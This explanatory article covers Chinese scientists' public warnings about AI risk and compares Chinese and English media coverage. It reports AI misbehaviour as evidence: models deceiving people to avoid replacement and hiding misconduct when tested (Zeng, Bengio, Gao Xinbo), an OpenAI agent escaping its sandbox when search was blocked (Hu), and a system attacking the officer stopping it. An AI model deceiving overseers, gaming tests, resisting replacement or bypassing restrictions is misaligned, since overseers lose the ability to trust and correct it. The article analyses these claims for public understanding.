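# Chinese scientists and public intellectuals warning about AI in popular media

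## Who speaks about AI risk in China, and through which channels

Public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) in China come mostly from university scientists and policy scholars. Four appear repeatedly in newspapers, on television and at conferences: the computer scientist Andrew Yao (姚期智, Yao Qizhi), the AI researcher Zeng Yi (曾毅), the engineer and former technology executive Zhang Yaqin (张亚勤, also written Ya-Qin Zhang) and the policy scholar Xue Lan (薛澜). Their subjects include criminal misuse of AI, its effects on society and the possibility that people could lose control of very capable systems. All four work at state institutions and also speak or sign statements abroad.

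Professors lead this discussion partly because of how China makes technology policy. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) writes that company executives often dominate the debate in the United States, while Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape it, and academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies. He writes that elite Chinese scientists first voiced concern publicly around 2020, and that this concern grew much faster in the first half of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

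### The four speakers

Yao earned doctorates in physics from Harvard (1972) and computer science from Illinois (1975), then held posts at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton, according to his official CV, Tsinghua University's *姚期智*. He has taught at Tsinghua, in Beijing, since 2004 and has headed its College of AI since April 2024. In 2000 he won the Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. Sheehan calls him perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, partly because graduates of his selective undergraduate programme, the "Yao Class", have founded leading AI companies. Yao also has political standing. Xinhua's *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024) reports a letter in which President Xi Jinping praised his work and urged him to do more.

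Zeng is a generation younger. He was about 30 when he joined the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2012, judging by the dates in *曾毅*, his entry in the online encyclopedia Baidu Baike, and he works there on AI modelled on the brain. According to *Yi Zeng* (2025), a profile from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), he is also founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, sits on China's national committee for AI governance, and has served on expert groups at the United Nations, UNESCO and the World Health Organization.

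Zhang comes from industry. After degrees at the University of Science and Technology of China and a doctorate in electrical engineering at George Washington University, he spent 16 years at Microsoft and then was president of the search company Baidu from 2014 to 2019. According to Tsinghua University's *Ya-Qin Zhang*, he now holds a chair at Tsinghua, where he founded the Institute for AI Industry Research, and sits on the boards of four public companies. None of the other three has a comparable business career.

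Xue's doctorate, from Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, is in engineering and public policy, not computer science. Tsinghua University's biography of him, *薛 澜*, lists him as dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua, counsellor to the State Council (China's cabinet), and chair of the national expert committee on AI governance, on which Zeng sits. In September 2021 the committee issued ethical norms, including that AI should always remain under human control. Sheehan points out that Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 echoed this wording.

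The four are also connected through Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue heads. Yao chairs its academic committee, according to Tsinghua University's *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*, and Zhang is one of its academic members, according to Tsinghua University's *Ya-Qin Zhang*. The Carnegie Council has listed Zeng as one of the institute's chief scientists. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of wide consensus than agreement among four unconnected people would be.

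### What the title of academician adds

Chinese media often introduce a scientist as an academician (院士, *yuanshi*), meaning a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) or the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The CAS's *Members* describes membership as the highest academic honour in science and technology, which the state confers for life. Elections take place every two years. *Science, engineering academies add members* (Wang, 2025) reports that the November 2025 election added 73 domestic members to the CAS, bringing the total to 908. The CAS also chooses foreign academicians from among non-citizens with high international standing who have furthered scientific exchange with China.

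The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) elected Yao a foreign member in 2004 and made him a full member after he gave up his US citizenship. His CV dates that change to 2016, and the academy announced it in February 2017. Zhang is a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The biographies of Zeng and Xue mention no academy membership. Zeng could easily be mistaken for an academician, which is an elected honour, because he is employed as a professor at the CAS, which runs research institutes as well as electing members.

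The title of academician brings money and influence, and people in China argue about it as well as admire it. *Academicians should not get to hog resources* (2017), a China Youth Daily commentary published in English by China Daily, complained that some academicians are invited to lead so many research programmes that they have hardly any energy for each. Beijing Review (2014) reported that many also hold administrative posts and help decide who gets research resources, and that there had been scandals over the elections.

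The title "academician" (院士) is still a convenient mark of authority for journalists. NetEase, a commercial portal, headlined a conference profile on its technology pages *重要嘉宾:清华大学张亚勤院士*, or "Important guest: Academician Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University". The headline uses the title where English would use "Professor", and the word "foreign" appears only further down the page.

How much the public defers to it is harder to establish. Li, writing for the science news site SciDev.Net, described a telephone survey of more than 1,000 people and six follow-up focus groups, conducted for a 2010–11 report on science communication. Respondents rated most of the 14 government sectors, including science, as relatively untrustworthy, but saw scientists as role models. This is some reason to expect that people would listen to a warning from a scientist when they might not listen to one from an official.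 But the survey is about fifteen years old, and its questions were about scientists in general, not academicians or AI.

CAS academicians must keep their public statements in line with the general policy of the Communist Party's Central Committee, according to a CAS code of conduct reported on by Sixth Tone, an English-language news site in Shanghai. Yao is the only CAS member among the four, so the code applies directly only to him. It does not forbid warnings about AI, and much of what Yao says is consistent with the party's own position, which now calls for human control of AI. But under the code, an academician who thought the party's AI policy reckless could not easily say so in public.

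### Outlets and formats

Three kinds of outlet carry these warnings. Party media are outlets that the Communist Party or the state runs for people in China, such as the newspaper People's Daily and the broadcaster CCTV. External media are state outlets for foreigners, mostly in English, such as the television channel CGTN and the newspaper China Daily. Commercial media are news, finance and technology outlets that depend on commercial revenue, such as NetEase and the business publisher Caixin, along with large social media accounts. The authorities license and supervise commercial media, but the party does not write their content.

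The same event can look quite different from one kind to the next. When Xi spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), an annual event in Shanghai, in July 2026, domestic readers got the text of the speech the next day in People's Daily's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026). An English item on the paper's website, People's Daily Online's *Xi delivers keynote speech at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), consisted of a single sentence reporting that he had given one. (Xinhua, the state news agency, put out a full English version that afternoon.)

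Texts also move between the three. A user uploaded to NetEase a short People's Daily Online post announcing Yao's appointment as dean of the College of AI, so party copy appeared on a commercial platform. The China Youth Daily commentary moved from a domestic newspaper to an English-language one. The logo at the top of a page is therefore not enough to show who wrote a text, in which language, and for whom.

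A newspaper interview gives an expert room to explain his views, though the interviewer frames the discussion. People's Daily's July 2026 interview with Xue, translated into English by the newsletter Pekingnology, moves between the dangers of AI and questions that invite praise for the party's foresight. A television programme can reach people who don't read technology news, but it leaves less time for qualifications. Short videos, often clips from longer talks, spread even further on phones but tend to omit the original date and occasion.

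Speeches and lectures can reach audiences that are unrepresentative of the Chinese public. In September 2024, Zeng told a Beijing seminar on the international governance of cyberspace that preventing AI risks is not a contest between countries for international influence. The remark appeared in English in China Daily's *AI risk prevention and safety governance are not about countries competing* (2024). In November 2025, he lectured on global AI governance at Peking University's Yenching Academy, according to the academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*. The academy is a graduate college that draws most of its students from abroad.

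In March 2024 CGTN published a video interview in English in which Zeng set out three roles that AI might come to play: a tool, a "quasi-member of society", or an enemy of human beings. CGTN makes its English programmes for viewers abroad, so the interview shows what Zeng was willing to tell a foreign audience and what a state broadcaster was willing to air to them. It is not evidence that Chinese state television told viewers in China that AI might become their enemy. Zeng may well have said the same in Chinese on CCTV, but only a Chinese broadcast or text could show that.

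Most foreigners can read Xue's interview only in English, like the CGTN piece, but the original appeared in Chinese in the party's own newspaper. It is therefore evidence that readers in China were told what he said in it, that loss of control is the most worrying category of AI risk.

### The vocabulary of risk

A handful of terms carry most of the argument.

| English | Chinese | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
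| Safety or security | 安全 (*anquan*) | One word for both; the context has to decide |
| Loss of control | 失控 (*shikong*) | People can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system |
| Existential risk | 生存风险 (*shengcun fengxian*) | A risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 通用人工智能 | AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks |
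| Superintelligence | 超级智能 | AI that far surpasses people in nearly every intellectual task |

Loss of control (*shikong*) and existential risk overlap but are not the same. A company might lose control of one AI system for an afternoon and then shut it down. The risk is existential only if the loss is permanent and threatens humanity as a whole. *Shikong* is also an everyday word that newspapers can use for a skidding car or runaway prices, so readers can't tell from the word alone in a headline how serious a danger the writer means.

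In the classic argument, AGI leads to superintelligence by improving itself. A 2021 paper by Gao Wen, the director of a major Chinese AI laboratory, and colleagues describes how an AGI able to improve itself repeatedly could set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human abilities far behind. According to Sheehan, Gao and his co-authors expected catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. Someone who warns about superintelligence may therefore worry little about the AI now on sale. Warnings about "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, concern systems that exist already or soon will.

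People who warn about AI in China commonly divide the risks into three categories, which Xue used in his People's Daily interview: malicious use or misuse, loss of control, and systemic risk, meaning AI's effects on different parts of society. He thinks misuse and loss of control have already begun to emerge, while the effects on society are only starting to appear because AI is not yet used widely enough. These categories help readers interpret the warnings, since a call for "AI safety" may be about fraud, loss of control or jobs.

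*Anquan* causes the most trouble in translation because it can mean "safety" or "security", depending on context. It is the "safety" in International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings Chinese and Western researchers together, and the "security" in "national security". Scientists at an IDAIS meeting in London signed a joint statement in April 2026, and Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints it in both Chinese and English. In the statement, the compound 生物安全 (*shengwu anquan*) corresponds to "biosafety" in a passage on laboratory containment levels and to "biosecurity" in another on defences against biological attack.

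The choice between "safe" and "secure" matters more when the speaker is a politician. Xi's WAIC speech has two official versions, the Chinese *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026) and the English *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026). In Chinese, Xi calls for 强化风险意识，确保安全可控, which the official English translates as "we should strengthen risk-awareness and ensure that AI is secure and controllable". "Safe and controllable" would have been equally faithful. "Secure" may make English readers think of hackers, foreign suppliers and state power, while "safe" may make them think of AI systems behaving in unintended ways.

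The surrounding sentences do not settle whether *anquan* here means "safe" or "secure". Xi goes on to demand that AI always stay under human control, which favours "safe", but then objects to countries that stretch the idea of national security, which favours "secure". His translators seem to have noticed the ambiguity, because they later translate a single *anquan* as "safety and security".

Sheehan uses the surrounding text to judge whether *anquan* means safety or security. For years, he notes, when party leaders called for AI that was *anquan*, reliable and controllable, the context suggested national security and sovereign control over the technology. In July 2024 the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy, called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. It listed this alongside food and drug safety, disaster relief and protection against biological hazards,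 so he concludes that the term referred to large-scale threats to the public rather than the political content of chatbots. His method works on a long document with a clear structure, but a ten-second clip of an academician saying *anquan* provides much less context.

### Chronology

- **Around 2015:** Essays for general readers in China begin to ask whether advanced AI could endanger humanity.
- **March and May 2023:** Chinese scientists, Zeng among them, sign international open letters that call for a pause in training the most powerful models and for treating extinction from AI as a global priority.
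- **October 2023:** Yao and Zhang launch IDAIS with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.
- **February 2025:** Chinese institutions found the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that serves as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.
- **July 2026:** Xi, opening WAIC in Shanghai, calls for timely measures to prevent loss of control.

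## Andrew Yao: powerful models come without guarantees and may deceive

Yao's warning grows out of his own field. Theoretical computer scientists prove things about methods of calculation: that a sorting method always returns a sorted list, for instance, or that breaking a code would mean solving a problem that mathematicians believe to be extremely hard. Nobody can yet give a comparable proof that a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, will behave as its makers intend. Pieced together from his talks and interviews between 2024 and 2026, his case runs as follows:

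1. Computer scientists can prove that a classical algorithm works, but they have no such guarantee for large models.
2. A sufficiently capable model may deceive people.
3. AGI is arriving faster than people expected.
4. Scientists and governments should therefore strengthen safety work now.

Yao came closest to making the whole argument at once in a July 2025 interview. He spoke there of AGI becoming too clever for people to control, but he discussed deception only in separate remarks at about the same time.

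### What he said, from 2023 to 2026

In June 2023, Yao and Stuart Russell discussed AI safety and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want) at a conference in Beijing, as Wallstreetcn reported in *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023). Yao gave a fuller account in a keynote at WAIC on 4 July 2024. According to an English summary by the organisers, the Institute for AI International Governance's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), he began with the risks of advanced models, including existential threats. He then said that large models tend to remember private data and that research on protecting users' privacy is still at an early stage.

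At the same conference he said that AI had made data security 100 times harder to manage. Sun (2024), in *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder*, an article for the English edition of the technology outlet TMTPost, gives no calculation for the figure, which is probably best read as emphasis. Yao added that computing power is more frightening now because it can solve problems that used to be unsolvable. He quoted Alan Turing on how it is impossible to predict what machines will do once they have enough computing power.

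Raj Reddy, another Turing laureate, forecast that AI could lift world output from $100 trillion to $1,000 trillion, but the top of Sun's article makes the forecast look like Yao's. The headline names Yao, and the line directly below it says "he" made the forecast. The body of the article credits Reddy, who argued that people should not stop progressing out of fear, and Longport (2024) also credits him.

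Shanghai's newspapers made Yao sound milder. On 5 July 2024 the daily Wenhui Bao gave him one sentence, in Chinese, which said that AI touches almost every industry and so creates every type of risk, and that scientists, officials, lawyers and economists therefore all need to help govern it. Sun has nearly the same remark in English, but ties it to data security. The Chinese article does not include the factor of 100, the quotation from Turing or the word "frightening". Two days later the Xinmin Evening News covered him as an educator, with figures for the Yao Class (663 graduates, 44.6% of whom chose to study or work in China) and for his new college, which planned to train 100 doctoral students a year.

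In February 2025, Yao spoke at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. Guangming Online, the website of a national party newspaper, reported the speech in Chinese. He said that DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of low-cost models, had made more innovation possible and had also brought "many risks and challenges" (诸多风险挑战), so countries needed to cooperate. The reporter attributes the article's stronger language to foreigners, citing Duncan Cass-Beggs of a Canadian think tank on loss of control (失控) and Max Tegmark of MIT on existential risk (生存性风险).

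"Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people," Yao reportedly said in or around June 2025, and he called for attention to "existential risks". This is his starkest statement and the hardest to trace. It appears on 4o4-ai, a website that summarised a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns against building superintelligence. MIRI cited the South China Morning Post, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong. MIRI was collecting statements to show that China is willing to engage on AI governance, so it had a reason to pick strong ones. The 4o4-ai summary also contains at least one error, dating the founding of CnAISDA to June 2025 instead of February.

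The English wording also leaves it unclear what Yao said in Chinese. If he used the common verb 会 (*hui*), he may have meant that clever models will deceive people, or only that they are able to.

Yao's remarks at WAIC in July 2025 are better documented. Jin (2025) interviewed him for Yicai Global, the English service of a Shanghai financial news group, in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. Yao said that AGI would bring many commercial applications, and that this made safety more important because AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. He cited several experts who had argued that AI might become smarter than people once AGI arrives, and then be hard to control. He also said that people everywhere could enjoy a better life if safety governance worked well, and he recommended Shanghai as a centre for it.

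Jin's headline includes the word "urgent", but her text does not. The headline of GMT8 Press' *Yao Qizhi* (2025), an English version of a news flash on the same remarks, calls the governance of AI security "a long-term project". (Jin writes "safety"; both words translate *anquan*.) A task can be both urgent and long, but readers would expect emergency measures from the first headline and a research programme from the second. Zhang (2025), in *Shanghai Kicks Off 2025 WAIC, Spotlighting Innovation, Ethics, and International Collaboration*, reports only Yao's concern that a few countries or companies might keep the benefits of AI to themselves, and does not mention guarantees or control in connection with him.

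A year later the mismatch was reversed, and the headline was more alarming than the article. On 18 July 2026 China Newsweek, a magazine belonging to a state news agency, published a Chinese article headed 知名院士，发出警醒, roughly "Famous academician sounds a warning". The article doesn't warn of catastrophe. Yao told a WAIC forum that morning that applying AI to almost any field could produce surprising results, and that the important question was how people could form better teams with AI tools. He warned that even MIT and Tsinghua would stay at the front only if their teachers and students adapted quickly.

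That evening, at a closed-door meeting, he gave a much darker list of three major risks from frontier AI: misuse, long-horizon loss of control and cognitive erosion. The list comes from an English report, the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), which does not define the terms. In AI research, "long-horizon" usually describes tasks of many steps that a system carries out over hours or days, though Yao may have meant the distant future. Cognitive erosion is presumably the weakening of people's own thinking as they leave more of it to machines. Xue's list in People's Daily also includes misuse and loss of control, but it has effects on society in general instead of effects on the mind. Yao does not list deception separately, although operators could lose control of a model that deceives them.

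Chinese readers who search for Yao's views from that week can also find quotations that he may never have said. Sina's *83岁中科院院士姚期智喊话AI治理* (2026) attributes to him a call for an ethical red line and warnings about deepfakes and data leaks. According to a note at the bottom, AI generated the article. The article gives his age as 83, although Jin had given it as 78 a year earlier.

### How well the argument holds up

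The claim about guarantees is the most solid part of Yao's warning. Proving an algorithm correct requires an exact definition of a correct result. That is easy to write for sorting a list but very hard to write for answering any question honestly and helpfully. Developers also build a large model by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs look right, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line, and they can't simply read off from those numbers what the model will do next.

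The lack of guarantees and the possibility of deception are much more worrying together than either would be alone. Without a proof of safety, people can still rely on testing, as they mostly do with aircraft. At WAIC 2024 the American AI critic Gary Marcus recommended something similar for AI, with independent bodies testing and auditing systems before companies deploy them widely, according to Wenhui Bao. But a model that can recognise a test, unlike an aircraft, might behave better during it, and then good results could no longer make up for the missing proof.

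4o4-ai repeats only Yao's conclusion about deception, so it is unclear what evidence he gave. Chinese readers could find some elsewhere that month. *AI教父:AI模型已出现欺骗、撒谎等危险行为* (Nolan, 2025), a Fortune article that appeared in Chinese on 5 June, reported Yoshua Bengio's view that leading models already showed signs of deception, cheating, lying and self-preservation. Gao Xinbo, the president of Xidian University, went further at WAIC 2026. He said that once AI can reason, plan and use tools, it can understand the blind spots in its safeguards and deceive strategically, according to *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线* (Long and Wang, 2026) in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

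Bengio and Gao were summarising, and neither article describes an experiment in enough detail for a reader to judge it. Their remarks support "can deceive" better than "will deceive", because the ability to mislead people does not by itself give a system a reason to do so. Yao needs only the weaker claim, since good behaviour in tests is poor assurance if nobody can rule deception out.

There is now more concrete evidence of loss of control. In *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗*, published in Science and Technology Daily, Hu (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that was looking for the author of a blog post during training. When the system blocked its access to search engines, the agent found a hole in its closed environment and reached an outside chatbot. Staff later ended the run. The agent got around a restriction, as Yao's list would lead one to expect, but Hu does not report that it lied to anyone.

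Yao's claim about speed is vaguer. In Jin's interview he gives no date for AGI and does not say whose expectations it has beaten. Marcus had argued the opposite at WAIC 2024, that large models might have reached diminishing returns. Events since then favour Yao. In July 2026 Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, said that AI's success rate on programming tasks had risen from about 5% to 88% in a year, as Long and Wang reported. He put the best models' completion rate for whole scientific discoveries at only 3%, and attributed the gap to the speed of feedback, since a computer can check code within seconds while an experiment may take months.

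However, the case for more safety work does not depend much on when AGI arrives. According to Sun, Zhou told WAIC in 2024 that only 1% of the world's AI resources went into alignment or safety. If that is even roughly right, Yao's call for more research would be reasonable even if AGI is a long way off. If AGI arrives soon, it is harder to be confident that the research will finish in time.

### The remedies

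Yao's most ambitious remedy, "Provably Safe AGI", directly addresses the missing guarantees. He presented it in his 2024 keynote as part of a theoretical framework for the field. The idea is to build AI with a mathematical proof that it will stay within stated limits. If this worked, it would cover deception as well, because the proof would hold however clever the system became. But researchers would have to turn "does not deceive people" into a mathematical condition and prove it about a system that acts in a world they can describe only roughly.

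Other Chinese scientists think building safety into the mathematics is a long way off. At WAIC 2026, Xiong Hui of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) described three levels of safety: AI that does not dare to do harm, AI that is unable to, and AI that does not want to. Mathematical safety belongs to the second level. Long and Wang report that Xiong said most current work is still at the first level, which relies on laws and penalties, and that the gap at the other two is very large.

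Yao can already show results for one remedy, evaluation. He called for it in 2024, along with alignment research and a governance framework suited to China, and in July 2026 he presented his Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and automated testing. He said then that AI safety cannot come from isolation and needs open methods, shared standards and reproducible evaluations. This approach suits the problem of misuse well because a laboratory can measure how much help a model gives with a cyberattack, and a laboratory in another country can repeat the measurement without trusting the first.

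It works much less well against deception. A model that behaves differently when tested would pass in both countries, and open methods may make the problem worse, since developers train models on public text that can include descriptions of the tests. A benchmark also can't measure cognitive erosion, because it tests the model and the damage would be to its users. Yao comes closest to an answer in his remarks on education at WAIC 2026. China Newsweek summarised the lesson as less memorising and repetitive training, and more critical thinking.

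Yao does not ask developers to slow down in any of these accounts, though he has also signed joint statements at IDAIS. By October 2026 Hu was describing American calls for a slowdown to Chinese readers, including one from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wanted to gain time for safety work. Yao's premises give that proposal some support. If proofs are far off and a capable model could fool the tests, more research will help only if it succeeds before such models are widely used. He has not explained to these audiences what should happen if it doesn't.

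## Zeng Yi: superintelligence should wait until it can be shown to be safe

Zeng Yi advises slowing down if safety research falls behind. *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence") ran in Chinese on page 7 of People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, on 9 January 2026. In it, Zeng gave this advice in a conversation with the paper's commentator Peng Fei. Peng opened with an October 2025 statement whose signatories wanted developers to hold off on superintelligence. He asked why people are so enthusiastic about AGI and so uneasy about what might come after it.

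### What he told People's Daily

Zeng described AGI as still a tool, one that processes information about as well as a person does, and he expects it to have many uses. Superintelligence, he said, would surpass people in every respect and come close to being alive. It would have its own consciousness, and people would struggle to understand or control much of what it thought and did. He said everyone hopes it will be "super-altruistic", but asked what would happen if it were "super-evil".

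Zeng's definition of superintelligence is unusually demanding because it requires consciousness, while most definitions mention only ability. His warning doesn't depend on that requirement, since a system that pursued the wrong goal very competently would be dangerous whether or not it was conscious. The definition also makes it hard to know when to slow down, because there is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine. And if Gao Wen's "intelligence explosion" is possible, an AGI might become superintelligent without any new decision by its makers.

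Peng then raised the objection that earlier technological revolutions also upset society, but people ended up with the benefits. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University had made the same case to Wenhui Bao in May 2023. He said that manufacturers gave cars brakes before selling them in large numbers, and that engineers were still adding safety features such as airbags a century later.

Zeng replied that superintelligence is unlike any earlier tool because it may think for itself. He said its main risks are failed alignment and loss of control (失控), which go well beyond the risks to jobs, privacy and education. Even a small mismatch between its goals and human values could end in catastrophe if its abilities amplified the error. This is a reasonable answer to Liang's example of cars, because engineers improved them by studying crashes, and that method works only if people survive the early failures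 and can still make repairs.

Two months earlier, according to Yenching Academy, he had told students at Peking University that an AI ordered to finish a difficult computation "regardless of cost" might eliminate people in order to have all the computers to itself. He also described what he called a true military case, in which a system ordered to destroy its targets at all costs tried to attack the officer who was stopping it. The story closely resembles one that Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel, told in 2023 and later corrected, saying it was a thought experiment. Zeng may have had a different case in mind, but he gave no details that would let anyone check it.

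Developers now try to prevent such misunderstandings partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer. Zeng thinks this will probably fail for superintelligence. He did not tell People's Daily why, but a reason follows from his definition. Raters can reward good conduct only if they recognise it, and he expects people not to understand many of a superintelligence's actions. He is more hopeful about present problems such as privacy leaks and false information. For those he recommends a cycle in which testers attack a model, developers strengthen it and evaluators check the result.

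He concluded that safety must be the "first principle" of superintelligence and that developers should not weaken safeguards to protect performance. He said that governments have a duty to prevent reckless development while there are no rules, and that the world needs an effective international body. In his view, it is better to slow the pace slightly (稍稍放慢节奏) than to lead humanity into a danger it could never recover from.

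"Slightly" is a modest request given that danger. Zeng set no date, described no test that developers would have to pass, and did not ask any Chinese laboratory to wait. He also praised China's Global AI Governance Initiative, so a reader could conclude that the people who need to slow down are mostly abroad.

### What the English excerpt leaves out

China Daily published excerpts as *Superintelligence development* (2026) on its website on 12 February and in print the next day. The headline, which includes the words "Better slow than sorry", is bolder than the original's, but the text is milder. The editors removed Peng's questions and joined Zeng's answers into a continuous statement.

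| Subject | People's Daily (Chinese) | China Daily (English) |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Leading models deceive people to avoid replacement, and hide misconduct when they notice a test | Left out |
| Central risk | Failed alignment and loss of control | Left out, though superintelligence is "less controllable" |
| Source of the danger | Superintelligence will inevitably learn bad human behaviour from online data | Left out |
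| The race | Peng says some developed countries have the accelerator "to the floor" | Left out |
| Greatest responsibility | Especially "developed countries" with advanced technology | "Countries with advanced AI technologies" |

The missing lines about deception matter most because they are Zeng's only evidence in the interview that today's systems already misbehave. They also help explain why repeated testing may not be enough for superintelligence. Chinese readers got this evidence in the party's main newspaper, although Zeng did not name the studies, while foreign readers got the conclusion without it.

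The editors may have made the cuts to save space. Politics is not an obvious explanation, because although they removed the most frightening material, they also removed Peng's complaint about developed countries, which a state newspaper might have wanted foreigners to read. Oddly, the last change in the table makes the English sentence apply to China too. The Chinese sentence applies mainly to the United States and its allies, because China classes itself as a developing country.

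### From outside rules to a moral machine

Slowing down would only gain time, which Zeng wants to use to build AI that behaves well because it cares about others, not merely because it follows human rules. He told People's Daily that the safer ideal is a superintelligence that develops moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself. In the terms Xiong Hui used at WAIC, Zeng hopes for AI that does not want to do harm, whereas Yao's proofs would make AI unable to do it.

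He gives the stages in English slides for a talk, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*. Each depends on the ones before it:

1. **Self-perception.** The machine has a model of its own body and recognises itself.
2. **Telling itself from others.** It grasps that other beings have their own bodies and points of view.
3. **Cognitive empathy.** It works out what someone else believes or wants, an ability that psychologists call theory of mind.
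4. **Emotional empathy.** It responds to another's pain or distress as something like its own.
5. **Altruism.** It helps without an instruction to do so.
6. **Moral intuition, reasoning and decisions.** It judges what is right in situations that its makers did not foresee.

Zeng's laboratory has tried to reproduce the early stages with robots and computer models of the brain. The slides list work on recognition in a mirror (2017), theory of mind (2020) and robot pain (2022). A 2023 model reproduced the rubber-hand illusion, in which a person comes to feel that a fake hand is part of their own body. The group has since worked on altruism too. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines theory of mind with an artificial agent's ability to imagine itself in a situation. Zeng describes the altruistic behaviour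 in his earlier robot work as "very initial", and it is still far from a superintelligence with a conscience.

For Chinese audiences, he explains the idea with a story that nearly all of them know. Sima Guang, an eleventh-century statesman, is said to have saved a drowning playmate as a boy by smashing the water vat the child had fallen into. Zhao Yutong (2026), in *聪明的AI，会像司马光一样"砸缸"吗？*, reported for the newspaper China Science Daily on a public discussion of the story at Renmin University in Beijing, where Zeng now holds a chair. Zeng said nobody had taught the boy to attempt a rescue, but the boy knew from experience that water is dangerous and that a hard object breaks a vat, and he could put himself in the other child's place.

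Zeng accepts that a trained AI could also rescue the child from the vat, but he does not think it would have the same moment of insight. That insight would matter in an emergency unlike anything in the training data, where a system that had only learned patterns might do nothing or make things worse. Zeng's team therefore wants AI to interact with an environment, learn to consider others, and develop something like moral intuition through that experience.

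The slides also draw on the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming, who taught that people have an innate knowledge of good and evil and must act on it. They use Confucian harmony and the African idea of ubuntu, "I am because we are", to support the larger aim of a "symbiotic society" of people, other living beings and AI. The *Laboratory Profile* of the Beijing Key Laboratory of Artificial Intelligence Safety and Superalignment gives a similar goal, to guide superintelligence towards "harmonious coexistence with humanity". Zeng lists that laboratory as his first affiliation in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), a paper he led.

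"Co-alignment" means that people would have to change too. In the slides, Zeng writes that alignment with human values is "not enough" and that those values must be able to adapt, which people will find harder than machines will because human minds evolve slowly. He has some grounds for wanting human values to change, since people could treat animals and each other better. But if people's values conflict with those of a powerful AI, somebody has to decide which side should adapt, and a superintelligence with bad goals could tell people that they were the ones who needed to change. This problem did not come up in Zeng's interview with People's Daily, where he spoke only of AI meeting human expectations.

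### A plan that depends on a breakthrough

Zeng has said since 2023 that today's AI only seems intelligent. He told Wenhui Bao that a large model has no "I", so it can't tell itself from others, take their point of view or feel empathy. If a user writes "I'm unhappy" and the model asks how it can help, it has only connected one piece of text with another. In the autumn of 2026 he told the Renmin University audience that AI is still a tool and does not even deserve to be called an assistant. Yet his long-term plan for safety requires machines with the self and empathy that he says today's machines lack.

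He replies that current methods will not produce such machines and that science needs a breakthrough. He told People's Daily that aligning superintelligence urgently requires completely new thinking. Yenching Academy reported that at Peking University he advised students to start small, for example by simulating a single neuron, and to start now, because major breakthroughs often come only after decades of work.

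This makes the position consistent. Zeng's claim is about selfhood, not skill, so the rapid progress in programming that Zhou Bowen described at WAIC does not refute it. But that progress suggests that AI can become very capable without the kind of understanding Zeng has in mind, so developers might reach superhuman ability long before anyone knows how to build a machine with moral intuition. If the necessary science takes decades, slowing down slightly will not be enough, and his premises support a much longer wait than he requested.

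Zeng's plan could create new dangers even if it succeeds. A machine that understands what people feel can comfort them better, but it can also manipulate them better, and a machine with a sense of self may try to protect itself. People have empathy and moral intuition and still commit terrible crimes. The plan requires the machine's concern for others to remain stable as its power grows, and none of the robot experiments on Zeng's list tested this.

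At a forum in Beijing on 25 July 2026, Zeng said that controlling AI would take both an internal architecture for empathy and external rules, according to Zhao Jiahong, Liu Yuan and Kong Renyuan (2026), in *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议"让AI做成好事"*, a Chinese report by China News Service. He also said that systems without understanding can behave so badly because models mirror human society, and their conduct reflects statistical patterns in internet text. On this view, a model can deceive people without having any self to protect, because its training text is full of people who deceive each other.

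Zeng's team has catalogued 176 types of negative human behaviour and has so far found fewer than 30 of them in large models. He takes this to mean that many risks are still hidden. It could also mean that models do not pick up most of these behaviours, or that developers have already trained them out. The report does not describe how the team tested the models, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

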